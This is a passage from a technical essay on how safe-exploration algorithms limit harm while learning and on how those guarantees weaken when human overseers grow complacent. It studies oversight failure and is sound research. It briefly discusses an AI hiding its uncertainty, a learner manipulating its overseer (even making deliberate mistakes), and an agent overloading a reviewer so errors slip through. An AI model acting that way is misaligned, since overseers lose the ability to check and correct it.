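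Plaut also considers Amodei and colleagues' concern that people may not be able to keep up with the requests. Plaut thinks nobody should deploy a high-stakes system without at least partial supervision. But commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway, which is one reason to study abstention.

A system with aims of its own might also avoid asking for help or hide its uncertainty. Plaut agrees that this is likely, and proposes making requests for help part of training rather than using them to catch such a system after deployment. Designers would keep the system uncertain about its true objective during training so that it has a reason to ask. This reply assumes that the training works as intended, which none of the theorems address.

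The proofs about asking for help also require the mentor to follow one fixed policy. The learner reuses old answers for as long as it runs, so an answer the mentor gave while still learning could keep causing harm after the mentor changed their mind.

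## Do the guarantees survive in neural networks and realistic tasks?

The learners in these theorems mostly choose among a few web pages, move through a small table of states, or weigh a short list of features. A neural network has thousands to billions of parameters, and it lacks some of the things the proofs need.

One thing the guarantees need is a valid confidence bound. For a web page, the width of the confidence interval follows from the number of trials. A neural network may never see the same input twice, and its prediction for a new input depends on everything else it has learned, so no simple count gives the width. In *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) describe such bounds as difficult to maintain for general functions. They also note that the regret bound for Neural UCB, an earlier method of this kind for neural networks, can grow in proportion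 to the number of rounds.

The proofs also assume that the learner can represent the true average rewards and costs, a condition called realizability. If the learner can't, more data may only make it more confident in a wrong value. Many bounds grow with the number of states and actions. A language model that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about $10^{470}$ different texts, so a bound that grows with that number is useless.

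Finally, the learner needs a cost signal, a number that rises when harm occurs. It can't limit harm that the signal fails to record.

### How researchers build the tests

In a simulation, researchers can define the harm themselves. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a wide variety of simulated tests. A robot, such as a small car, earns reward for reaching goals, pushing a box or pressing buttons. The simulator adds to a harm score whenever the robot runs into a hazard, for example by entering a forbidden area or touching a vase. In the published comparisons, the limit on the total harm score per episode is 25.

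The tables in that work score finished policies, so they leave out the harm done during training. A policy with a final cost of 24 passes even if it exceeded the limit in every training episode. Ji and colleagues do describe costs that swing above and below the limit during training, especially with penalty methods. The studies below measured violations during learning as well.

### A network with a conservative check

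Deb and colleagues found a way to run a conservative bandit without a confidence bound for each prediction. They work with costs instead of rewards, so the learner's total expected cost must never exceed $(1+\alpha)$ times the baseline's. Each round goes as follows:

1. The network predicts the cost of each of the $K$ actions in the current situation.
2. The learner draws an action at random. An action whose predicted cost is higher than the lowest one by $g$ has probability $1/(K+\gamma g)$, and the action with the lowest predicted cost gets the remaining probability.
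3. If the drawn action passes a safety check, the learner takes it. Otherwise, it plays the baseline.

With four actions, $\gamma=100$ and gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the three inferior actions have probabilities of 7%, 4% and 2%. The learner therefore tries all of them but rarely picks one that looks bad.

The safety check adds up the predicted costs of all experiments, the known costs of the baseline rounds and an allowance for the network's errors,

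$$16\sqrt{m\,\big(R+\ln(4/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of past experiments, and $R$ limits how much the network's total squared error can exceed that of the best function it could have used. The theory can limit the total error even if an individual prediction is badly wrong. Garcelon and colleagues used a single allowance in a similar way for ordinary bandits.

For a suitable network, Deb and colleagues proved that the floor holds with high probability and that regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ plus a term that grows only logarithmically with $T$, so the safety constraint still adds to regret rather than multiplying it. The proof assumes realizability, known baseline costs, a sufficiently wide network and inputs that the network can distinguish.

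The constants are again large. With $R=1$, the smallest value the analysis allows, and $\delta=0.05$, the allowance after 100 experiments is about 371. If the baseline has a cost of 0.8 per round and the limit is 10%, each round adds 0.08 to the budget, so covering the allowance takes about 4,600 rounds unless the experiments have lower costs than the baseline. The runs in the paper lasted 5,000 rounds.

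Deb and colleagues turned six public classification problems into bandit problems, in which the learner names a class and receives a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Their network, which had two layers and a width of 100, had lower regret than the linear method of Kazerouni and colleagues on all six problems. On four of them, the researchers also counted violations during learning, averaged over 100 runs. The versions with the safety check stayed within the limit, while the same algorithms without the check broke the limit more often.

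This is encouraging, but the baseline was weak because it always chose the same class. With ten equally common classes, its average loss is about 0.9 per round, the same as random guessing. A company's existing policy is usually much harder to match. The researchers also tried up to 21 combinations of settings to tune the learner, and they left out a random perturbation of the network that the proof uses. In a real application, each tuning run could cause harm, which a count of violations in the final runs would not include.

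### Starting from a cautious policy

For robots, a safe starting policy can come from a simulator or from old data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call this the prior policy. Their method, SOOPER, explores with a new policy and switches to the prior policy when there is a risk of exceeding the episode's harm budget.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and then follows the prior policy. If the budget is 25 and the robot has used 10, an estimate of 12 brings the total to 22, so the new policy may act. An estimate of 16 brings it to 26, which is over budget, so the prior policy acts instead. (The method also discounts later costs, which this example ignores.) StepMix, the earlier method for episodes with a floor, starts with the baseline and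 then explores. SOOPER can explore first and switch to the prior policy when the total would exceed the budget.

The learner improves its policy in a learned model of the world, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely earn more reward itself. The learner also receives a bonus for situations in which the model is uncertain, which encourages it to collect useful data.

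Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the budget and regret is sublinear. The proof needs a model whose error margins contain the true dynamics, and a prior policy that is safe under every model consistent with the initial knowledge. From any state, the prior policy's future cost must be no higher than that of the best permitted policy. This condition is hard to meet for a policy trained in a simulator, because the new policy may hand over control in a state the simulator's designers never considered.

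The theory also requires a large penalty for uncertainty. With a discount factor of 0.99, 16 state variables, noise of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, uncertainty is multiplied by 4,950. An uncertainty of only 0.01 at one step then adds about 50 to the predicted cost, twice the budget in the example. The practical version measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree. Wendl and colleagues found this measure reliable in their tests, but it misses errors that all the networks share.

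SOOPER was compared with other methods in five simulated tasks. The prior policy was trained with the wrong physics, and each method then continued learning with the right physics. The largest cost at any time during training was recorded separately from the finished policy's improvement in reward. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of the other methods that also did so. It also stayed within the limit when it learned from camera images, and when its prior policy came from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator.

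The most realistic test used a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five repetitions, SOOPER kept the measured cost within the limit during learning and finished with about twice the prior policy's reward. This is good evidence that the approach can work outside a simulator. But the guarantee covers expected cost, not the cost of each run. In most tests, each cost estimate was also an average over 128 runs, and an average can hide a bad run. The method also assumes that someone resets the system between episodes.

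### How far may a new policy depart from a safe one?

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) also starts from a safe policy but does not need a model of the world. The user sets a tolerance $\alpha$, such as a 25% chance of failure, and the method uses results from the safe policy to calculate how far the new policy may depart from it.

The new policy may make an action at most $\beta$ times as likely as the safe policy does, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

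$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a),\;\beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a)\big).$$

A very small $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the new policy. The table shows what happens with $\beta=2$ when there are three actions and the safe policy has run 100 times.

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Capped policy | Tries by safe policy | Failures | Weight of each try |
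|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 17% | 60 | 0 | 0.28 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 50% | 30 | 3 | 1.67 |
| C | 10% | 60% | 33% | 10 | 5 | 3.33 |

The weight is the action's probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the safe one. Each failure with action C counts 3.33 times because the capped policy would choose C 3.33 times as often. The calibration works as follows:

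1. Start with the smallest $\beta$ and calculate the weight $w_i$ of every past result.
2. Add one imaginary result for the next action. Give it the largest weight $w_{\max}$ that any action could have, and assume the worst possible loss $B$, which is 1 here.
3. Calculate the weighted average loss,
$$\hat R(\beta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}},$$
where $\ell_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
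4. If this is at most $\alpha$, try the next larger $\beta$. Stop at the first one that fails, and use the last one that passed.

For $\beta=2$, the estimate is $(3\times1.67+5\times3.33+3.33)/103.33$, or 24.2%. The other values are:

| $\beta$ | 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 8.9% | 17.6% | 24.2% | 28.8% | 36.8% |

With a tolerance of 25%, the method chooses $\beta=2$. The imaginary result makes the method more cautious when data are scarce. With ten past results instead of 100, in the same proportions, the imaginary result would make up a quarter of the total weight and so use up the whole tolerance by itself.

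The direction of the search matters because risk may not rise steadily with $\beta$. Picking the largest $\beta$ that looks safe anywhere on the list would favour values whose risk was underestimated by chance. Stopping at the first failure makes this error less likely.

To run the capped policy, the system draws an action from the new policy and sometimes rejects it and draws again. In the example, it always keeps A and B but keeps C only a third of the time. This also works for a language model, which has too many possible outputs to list, because the model can calculate the probability of any particular text.

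Prinster and colleagues proved that the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the average relative change in $\beta$ when one past result is replaced by another. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, a tolerance of 25% becomes a guarantee of 32.5%. The guarantee is also an average over the data sets and situations that might have come up, so an unlucky data set can lead to a policy that exceeds the tolerance. It requires a safe policy whose true risk is within the tolerance, and situations that keep coming from the same distribution.

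In later rounds, the past results come from several policies. The theorem covers only exact weights, but computing them would then require a sum over every order in which the data could have arrived, which is too slow. The practical method instead treats the data as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies. It also estimates the largest weight from a sample of actions, which can miss a rare action with a larger weight.

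### Medical answers and artificial molecules

The language-model result in Prinster and colleagues' paper uses a related method that filters claims rather than controlling a policy. The claims came from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. GPT-4o had split the answers into claims, and earlier researchers had checked the claims against reference answers. The method removes claims whose confidence score is below a threshold and aims to keep the share of false claims among the rest below a target.

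A stricter threshold can raise the share of kept claims that are false. If one of four claims is false and the threshold removes a true one, the false share rises from 25% to 33%. The method therefore starts with a safe threshold and relaxes it step by step, as in the search for $\beta$. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average false share stayed at or below every target tested. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more. This result is useful for a finished model, but it is weak evidence about harm during training because the model was not exploring or learning.

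The biomolecular experiment does test policy control during learning, though on artificial problems designed to resemble the search for useful biological sequences. Pythia, a language model with 14 million parameters, proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a program scored them and reported which were infeasible. In each round, the researchers trained the model on these results and recalibrated $\beta$ before it proposed more.

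Without control, more than 80% of the proposed sequences were soon infeasible. With control, the share of infeasible sequences stayed in line with the chosen tolerance, and the quality of the sequences still improved. Tolerances above 60% led to slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer tests on infeasible sequences. A 60% failure rate may be acceptable when a failure only wastes a test, but it would not be for a treatment given to patients.

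Stricter tolerances also held in smaller tests without a language model. On three data sets where the learner chose which examples to learn from, violations stayed at the 20% target during learning. In some cases, the finished model predicted more accurately than one trained without the controls.

### Limiting the cost that actually occurs

These methods allow more harm in some situations if there is less in others. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), which uses the same kind of random exploration as Deb and colleagues' method, applies its main limit to the average over all situations, so the best permitted policy may exceed that limit in some of them.

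Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, instead require the cost that actually occurs in each round to stay below a limit $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They consider actions such as drug doses, where a higher dose increases both the average side effects and how much they vary. Let $g$ be the strength of the dose between 0 and 1, $c$ the average cost at full strength, and $\kappa$ the size of the random variation. A dose is safe if

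$$g\Big(c+\kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)\le\tau.$$

Suppose $c=0.5$, $\kappa=0.2$ and $\tau=0.4$. A limit on expected cost allows $g=0.8$. The average cost then equals the limit, and if the variation is symmetric, about half of the patients exceed it. A limit on actual cost with $\delta=1\%$ allows only $g=0.36$.

The learner does not know $c$, so it estimates $c$ from the patient's features and uses a pessimistic value. It does not need a known safe policy because a dose of zero is always safe. Dragazis and Pacchiano proved regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ for $d$ features. This regret compares the learner with the best policy under the same strict limit, so it leaves out most of the benefit lost to caution. In the example, it excludes the 55% drop in the best permitted dose and its expected benefit that the strict limit causes.

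In simulations of 10,000 rounds with five or ten features, the new method exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, or about two per run. A method that limited only expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds, or about 1,300 to 2,400 per run, depending on how strict the limit was. All of these violations occurred during learning, and most of the difference arises because the two methods are designed to control different things.

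To keep the chance of any violation in 10,000 rounds below 1%, $\delta$ must be about one in a million. The permitted dose in the example then falls from 0.36 to 0.26. This drop is surprisingly small because the theory assumes that outcomes quickly become rarer as they become more extreme. If severe side effects are more common than the theory assumes, the calculation understates the risk.

Dragazis and Pacchiano also tested the method on battery data, with current as the dose and temperature as the cost. A language model turned the battery's recent history into 2,048 features. But the learner itself was linear, and the researchers used a linear model fitted to half of the data as the ground truth, so realizability held by construction. They reported regret for this test but not violations. The test shows that the method can run with many features, but not that it keeps a real battery safe.

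### When the cost signal misses harm

In the experiments that measured violations during learning, a safety check greatly reduced them, including on the physical race car. The largest network that learned under such a check had 14 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current language models. Larger networks may produce equally useful estimates of their own errors, but the theorems assume this without proving it.

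Errors in the cost signal would remain even with a larger model. A simulator records every broken vase, but a reviewer who checks medical answers or computer code will miss some mistakes. If the reviewer in the three-action example notices only one of the five failures with action C, the estimated risk of the full new policy falls from 36.8% to 14.2%. Every value of $\beta$ then passes, so the system adopts the new policy without a cap. If the original counts reflect the true failure rates, the policy's real risk is 33%, above the 25% tolerance.

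More data of the same kind would not reveal the error. The calibration weights correct for the change in the system's own behaviour, which the system can calculate exactly, but not for a reviewer who becomes less careful after the safe policy's results have been collected.

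## Why do the guarantees weaken when the overseer is learning too?

Most of the limits so far assume that an action does the same average harm for as long as the learner studies it. That stops being true when an overseer starts to check less, as the reviewer in the first section did after a quiet month.

### How overseers change with experience

The best records come from coding agents, AI systems that write and run code for a user and may ask for permission before they act. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic analysed how people use its own agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic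 interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but in about 17% of cases people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, rather than because they had caught an error. People who reached 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, so the figures don't show how much any one person changed.

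*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later experiment on whether people stop dangerous actions. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check by default, and testers may be less careful than real users because they have no project of their own to lose. In real use, though, people approve 97% of permission requests.

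The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they still pay attention to some things. But checking plans helps only if the agent follows them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Psychologists found similar effects long before coding agents existed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing when it failed. When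 monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well in both conditions. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that such complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Some of this change is deliberate. The people studied in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some lapses went unnoticed at the time, and people could keep approving actions without thinking about their content. A system therefore cannot infer from steady approval that anyone is still checking.

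### Old data, new conditions

A confidence bound uses all past results for an action to estimate one fixed average. Suppose an action earned 0.6 per round over 10,000 rounds while a reviewer caught most of its errors. The reviewer then becomes less careful, and the action earns 0.4 per round, below the floor of 0.45. After another 1,000 rounds, the action's average is still 0.58. Conservative UCB's simple interval, with the settings used earlier, gives a lower bound of 0.50, so the action still counts as safe.

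After the change, the lower bound takes nearly 7,000 rounds to fall to the floor. Over those rounds, the action earns about 340 units less than the floor requires. The 1,500 units it earned above the floor in the good period easily cover this shortfall if savings carry over, but if the limit applies in every round, each of those rounds is a breach.

The learner could discard old results, but it would then have less data. With only the last 1,000 results, the interval extends 0.25 to either side of the average. That is too wide to show that an action earning 0.6 is above a floor of 0.45, so the learner would return to the default even if the overseer never changed.

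### A default that stops being safe

The default matters more than any other action because the learner falls back on it when unsure. Wu and colleagues say it is reasonable to treat the default's value as known if the company has used it for a long time. With a human overseer, however, long use without trouble may make the default less safe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default earns 0.50 per round under a vigilant overseer and the floor is 0.45. The learner runs only the default for 400 rounds and builds a budget of 20 units. After this clean record the overseer checks less, more errors get through, and the default earns 0.40. Each round on the default now removes 0.05 from the budget instead of adding 0.05.

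| Rounds on the default | Default now earns | Balance the learner calculates | True balance, floor stays at 0.45 | Balance if the floor drops to 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 800 | 0.40 | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| 1,200 | 0.40 | 60 | −20 | 52 |

The learner still values the default at 0.50, so after 1,200 rounds it calculates a balance of 60, enough to cover 133 trials of an action that might earn nothing. The learner is actually already 20 units below the floor, and if those trials earn nothing, it will end up 80 below.

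A learner that added up the rewards it actually received would detect the decline. But a conservative bandit plays the default when its balance runs low, and doing so now increases the shortfall. It needs another action that earns at least 0.45 under the relaxed overseer, but it has no budget left to look for one.

The last column of the table shows the results when the floor is always 90% of the default's current value. This is close to Wu and colleagues' most general statement of their condition, which compares the learner's total with a share of what the default would have earned in each round. When the default falls to 0.40, the floor falls to 0.36, and every default round again adds 0.04 to the budget. The learner never breaks its limit, but over 10,000 rounds at the new level it has to earn only 3,600 units instead of the 4,500 originally promised.

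It can be fair for the guaranteed minimum to fall when the default performs worse. If demand for a product collapses, no algorithm can be expected to bring in last year's revenue. A lower minimum is harder to defend when the default has become worse because people have stopped checking it. The algorithm works with either the original default or the current one, so somebody has to decide in advance which one the guarantee refers to.

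A human fallback can also get worse. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, the rate was 28.4% before the doctors began using AI and 22.4% afterwards. A hospital that used unaided doctors as its baseline and allowed a 10% loss from the initial rate would have set its floor at 25.6%, and those doctors would later have fallen below it. The study was observational, so other differences between the two periods may explain part of the drop.

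### Harm that nobody records

The learner can adjust to a worse default only if it receives accurate reports of harm, and these often come from the overseer. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students, over a third of them students, to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The participants were told that the AI was 96% accurate, but over four blocks of ten recordings its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero.

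The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them answered before seeing the AI's answer, and these unaided answers did not get worse. But they often replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one, and answering first did not improve their final answers. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only 12.5% of all participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes. A real clinic would offer more information about each patient, and its AI would probably not fail this completely, but subtler failures should be harder to notice.

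Software has similar problems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults, and felt confident while missing defects with no visible signs.

To see the effect on a harm budget, suppose 200 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful and the reviewer detects them at the rates found in Anthropic's experiment. At 17%, the reviewer records 34 harmful actions. If the rate falls to 5%, the reviewer records only ten, so the agent appears much safer although it does as much harm as before. The true number could then rise to 680 before the reviewer recorded 34 again. The better record also gives the reviewer a reason to check even less.

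### What would have happened otherwise

In the example of the drifting default, the overseer relaxed because the learner had a clean record, so the learner's past actions changed the rewards available to it later. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) pointed out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that ordinary regret does not account for this effect.

They work with losses instead of rewards and let the loss in round $t$ depend on everything the learner has done so far, $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$. To calculate ordinary regret, one compares the learner's total loss with

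$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},\,y),$$

where $y$ is the best single action. Here the overseer reacts to what the learner really did, while the learner somehow plays $y$ in secret. This could never happen. Policy regret compares the learner's loss with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\,y,\dots,y),$$

the loss if the learner had played $y$ all along and the overseer had reacted to that.

Suppose a coding agent can submit small changes or large ones. A reviewer who receives mostly small changes stays attentive, and a small change then has a loss of 0.1 and a large one 0.2. A run of large changes overloads the reviewer, who then misses more errors, so every change, whether small or large, has a loss of 0.5. An agent that submits 1,000 large changes loses about 500. Its ordinary regret is close to zero, because a small change sent to the overloaded reviewer would also have had a loss of 0.5.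 Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm like this as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Submitting 1,000 small changes from the start would have lost only 100, so the agent's policy regret is about 400.

When the opponent is a human overseer, a learner can lower its policy regret through any influence on the overseer that reduces total loss, including manipulation. For example, if occasional visible mistakes keep people alert, as the flight-simulator results suggest they might, the learner could make some on purpose.

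### First impressions and long memories

Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent that reacts to the learner's actions. In their proof, the opponent knows the probabilities with which the learner chooses its first action. The opponent picks an action $y$ that the learner plays first with probability $p$. If the learner starts with $y$, its loss is 1 in every later round whatever it does, and otherwise its loss is 0 in every later round.

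The learner's expected loss is about $pT$, while playing any other action from the start would have lost nothing. With two actions, the opponent can choose the one with $p$ of at least one half, so the policy regret over 1,000 rounds is about 500 or more. The ordinary regret is zero, because all actions are equally good after the first round. As in "Heaven or Hell", the first choice is irreversible, but here the opponent's memory makes it so.

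No real overseer is this extreme, but first impressions can last. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports an experiment in which people's trust in an automated aid depended on its initial reliability and did not follow later changes.

A standard algorithm can do badly even against an opponent that doesn't hold a grudge. EXP3, a method for adversarial bandits, gives each action a probability based on past losses. Suppose the opponent sets each action's loss equal to its current probability under EXP3, much as an auditor might look hardest at whatever a company does most. EXP3 then drifts towards choosing all actions equally often. With four actions, it loses about 0.25 per round, while the average loss of a learner that stuck to any single action would shrink towards zero.

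The outlook is better if the opponent forgets. An opponent has memory $m$ if the losses depend only on the current action and the $m$ before it. Arora and colleagues showed how to adapt any bandit algorithm that has sublinear ordinary regret:

1. Divide the run into batches of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$.
2. At the start of each batch, ask the algorithm for an action and play it for the whole batch.
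3. At the end, give the algorithm the average loss over the batch, as if it had played a single round.

In the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the opponent may still be reacting to the previous action. After that, the losses are exactly what they would be if the learner had always played the current one. If the original algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the adapted one has policy regret of at most

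$$\tau\,R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The middle term comes from the rounds at the start of each batch, and the last from an incomplete batch at the end. With a suitable $\tau$, policy regret for an ordinary bandit grows as $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for ordinary regret. The table gives the bound for a million rounds when $R(J)=\sqrt{J}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, with $\tau$ chosen for each memory length.

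| Rounds the opponent remembers | Batch length | Bound on policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 740 | 41,000 |
| 100 | 3,400 | 91,000 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 205,000 |
| 10,000 | 74,000 | 481,000 |

If a round is one action by a coding agent, a reviewer's memory of the past week could easily cover thousands of rounds. The batch method can run without $m$ as an input, but the guarantee applies only if the batches are longer than $m$.

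The method also has no performance floor, and adding one would be difficult because each experiment now lasts a whole batch. Conservative UCB needed nine rounds of the default action before it could try an untested action once, so trying one for a batch of 740 rounds would require 6,660 default rounds first. During those rounds the learner would build a long, clean record, and people tend to check less after seeing one.

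### What adversarial guarantees cover

Bounds for adversarial bandits guarantee that, however rewards change, the learner does almost as well as the best single action would have done on the sequence of rewards that occurred. But a human overseer may respond differently to different actions, and the bounds do not compare the learner's performance with the rewards that a different way of acting would have produced. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret is meaningful against an opponent who ignores the learner's actions but has no natural interpretation against one who adapts.

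The adversarial version of Conservative UCB keeps its floor only because the default's reward is fixed and known. In the drifting example, that reward is the first thing to change.

### Safety limits under changing conditions

When harm is a separate cost, an adversary who controls the costs can prevent any learner from keeping both its regret and its violations of the harm limit sublinear. Mannor and colleagues (2009) showed this for regret measured against the best policy that meets the limit on average over the whole run.

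A small example shows why. In each of 1,000 rounds, a learner can work or wait, and its average cost over all the rounds must not exceed zero. Waiting earns and costs nothing. In the first 500 rounds, working earns 1 and costs 1. In the last 500, working earns nothing and either costs 1 or gives back 1. If it gives back 1, working in every round would meet the limit and earn 500. If it costs 1, the learner can meet the limit only by waiting in every round. The learner must decide how much to work before it knows which will happen. If it works in half of the first 500 rounds, it either exceeds the limit by 250 in total cost or misses 250 in reward.

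*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that keeps net violation sublinear even when an adversary sets the costs. But it guarantees only a fraction $\rho/(L+\rho)$ of the best permitted reward, minus a sublinear loss, where $L$ is the number of steps in an episode. With 20 steps, the fraction is 20% for $\rho=5$ and about 5% for $\rho=1$. If the costs come from a fixed distribution instead, regret and net violation both grow as $\sqrt{T}$, provided that $\rho$ is not too small.

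In the adversarial case, $\rho$ is the safety margin that a single policy can keep in *every* episode. Someone therefore has to find a policy that stays safe however the overseer behaves, and the default in the example does not. After each episode, the learner must also find out the cost of every action in every state, including actions it didn't take, which a busy reviewer could hardly provide.

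Between fixed and fully adversarial costs there is a middle case, in which conditions change by a limited amount. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, measure the change in costs as

$$C_G=\min_{g}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert\mathbb{E}[g_t]-g\big\rVert_1 ,$$

for a single constraint. Here $g_t$ lists the cost of every action in every state in episode $t$, and $g$ is whichever fixed list fits the whole run best. They calculate the same quantity for rewards and call the larger of the two $C$. Their algorithms have regret and positive violation of order $\sqrt{T}+C$.

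Suppose a reviewer relaxes and the cost of one action in one state rises from 0.1 to 0.3. In a run of a million episodes, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. If the change comes after 10,000 episodes and the reviewer's habits then stay the same, $C$ is 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000, and the bound is about 3,000 before constants and logarithms. If it comes halfway through, $C$ is 100,000. The sum also runs over all states and actions, so $C$ is also 100,000 if the early change affects 50 of them equally. If the reviewer keeps alternating between strict and lax, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound is no longer useful. The harm this result allows therefore depends mostly on how soon the overseer settles.

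The first of the algorithms, NS-SOPS, has to know $C$ in advance. It adds

$$\frac{C}{N}+\frac{C}{T}$$

to the usual margin of error for an action that it has tried $N$ times in a given state. With $C=2{,}000$, the first term alone is at least 1 until the action has been tried 2,000 times, and since costs lie between 0 and 1, the learner can conclude nothing about the action before then. Like SV-OPS, NS-SOPS runs any policy that *might* be safe, so a larger $C$ leads it to permit more of them.

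If $C$ is unknown, a second procedure runs several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess of $C$. In each episode, it chooses which copy to follow by a score that combines reward with a penalty for violations. This removes the need to know $C$, but a large $C$ still leads to more harm. Nobody can calculate the limit on harm in advance without some bound on how much the overseer will change, and that change may depend on what the learner does.

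Both papers on changing constraints also assume that the probabilities of moving from one state to the next stay fixed. A reviewer who interrupts more often changes those probabilities too, because an action that used to lead straight to the next step may now lead to a pause, a correction or a cancelled task.

These results give only weak guarantees because they have to hold whatever the overseer does. Real overseers have their own aims and usually want to avoid the same harm, and game theory offers ways to make use of that.

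## What do games between two learners guarantee along the way?

Game theory usually predicts that two players will end up in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Many learning methods eventually bring players close to an equilibrium. A harm budget also has to cover the rounds before that, and guarantees differ widely in how those rounds are counted.

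### Two players under one limit

Suppose two delivery firms compete for the same customers, and their combined emissions have to stay below a cap. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study problems of this kind, called constrained Markov games. One player tries to raise a reward and the other tries to lower it. Each moves through its own states, and the limit applies to the sum of their expected costs. A single algorithm updates both players' policies, along with a penalty on the combined cost. Over $T$ episodes, regret and violation are both at most of the order of

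$$(X+Y)\,L\,\sqrt{T(A+B)},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the numbers of states of the two players, $A$ and $B$ their numbers of actions, and $L$ the number of steps in an episode. With 20 states and five actions each, five steps and a million episodes, this is about 632,000 before constants and logarithms. If the limit is 5 units per episode, the most the pair could possibly exceed it by is five million.

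The result bounds only the net violation, so days well within the constraint can offset days that violate it. One firm's restraint can also offset the other's excess, because the bound applies only to the two firms combined.

The regret also leaves out the rewards the players actually got from playing each other while both were learning, because it scores each player's policies against the other's *equilibrium* policy.

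An AI system and its overseer would not fit this model well. In the model, each player's actions affect only that player's own state, but a reviewer who cancels a task changes the agent's state. The costs also have to come from a fixed distribution, because Mannor and colleagues proved an impossibility result for costs that an adversary controls.

### When "no violation" allows a growing total

*Multi-Agent Learning in Contextual Games under Unknown Constraints* (Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2023) uses the stricter measure, positive violation. Several players repeatedly choose actions after seeing a context, such as the weather or the state of a road network. Nobody knows beforehand which actions break the constraints. The method estimates each constraint from past results, assuming that similar actions in similar contexts have similar effects. It then plays only actions that *might* satisfy the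 constraints.

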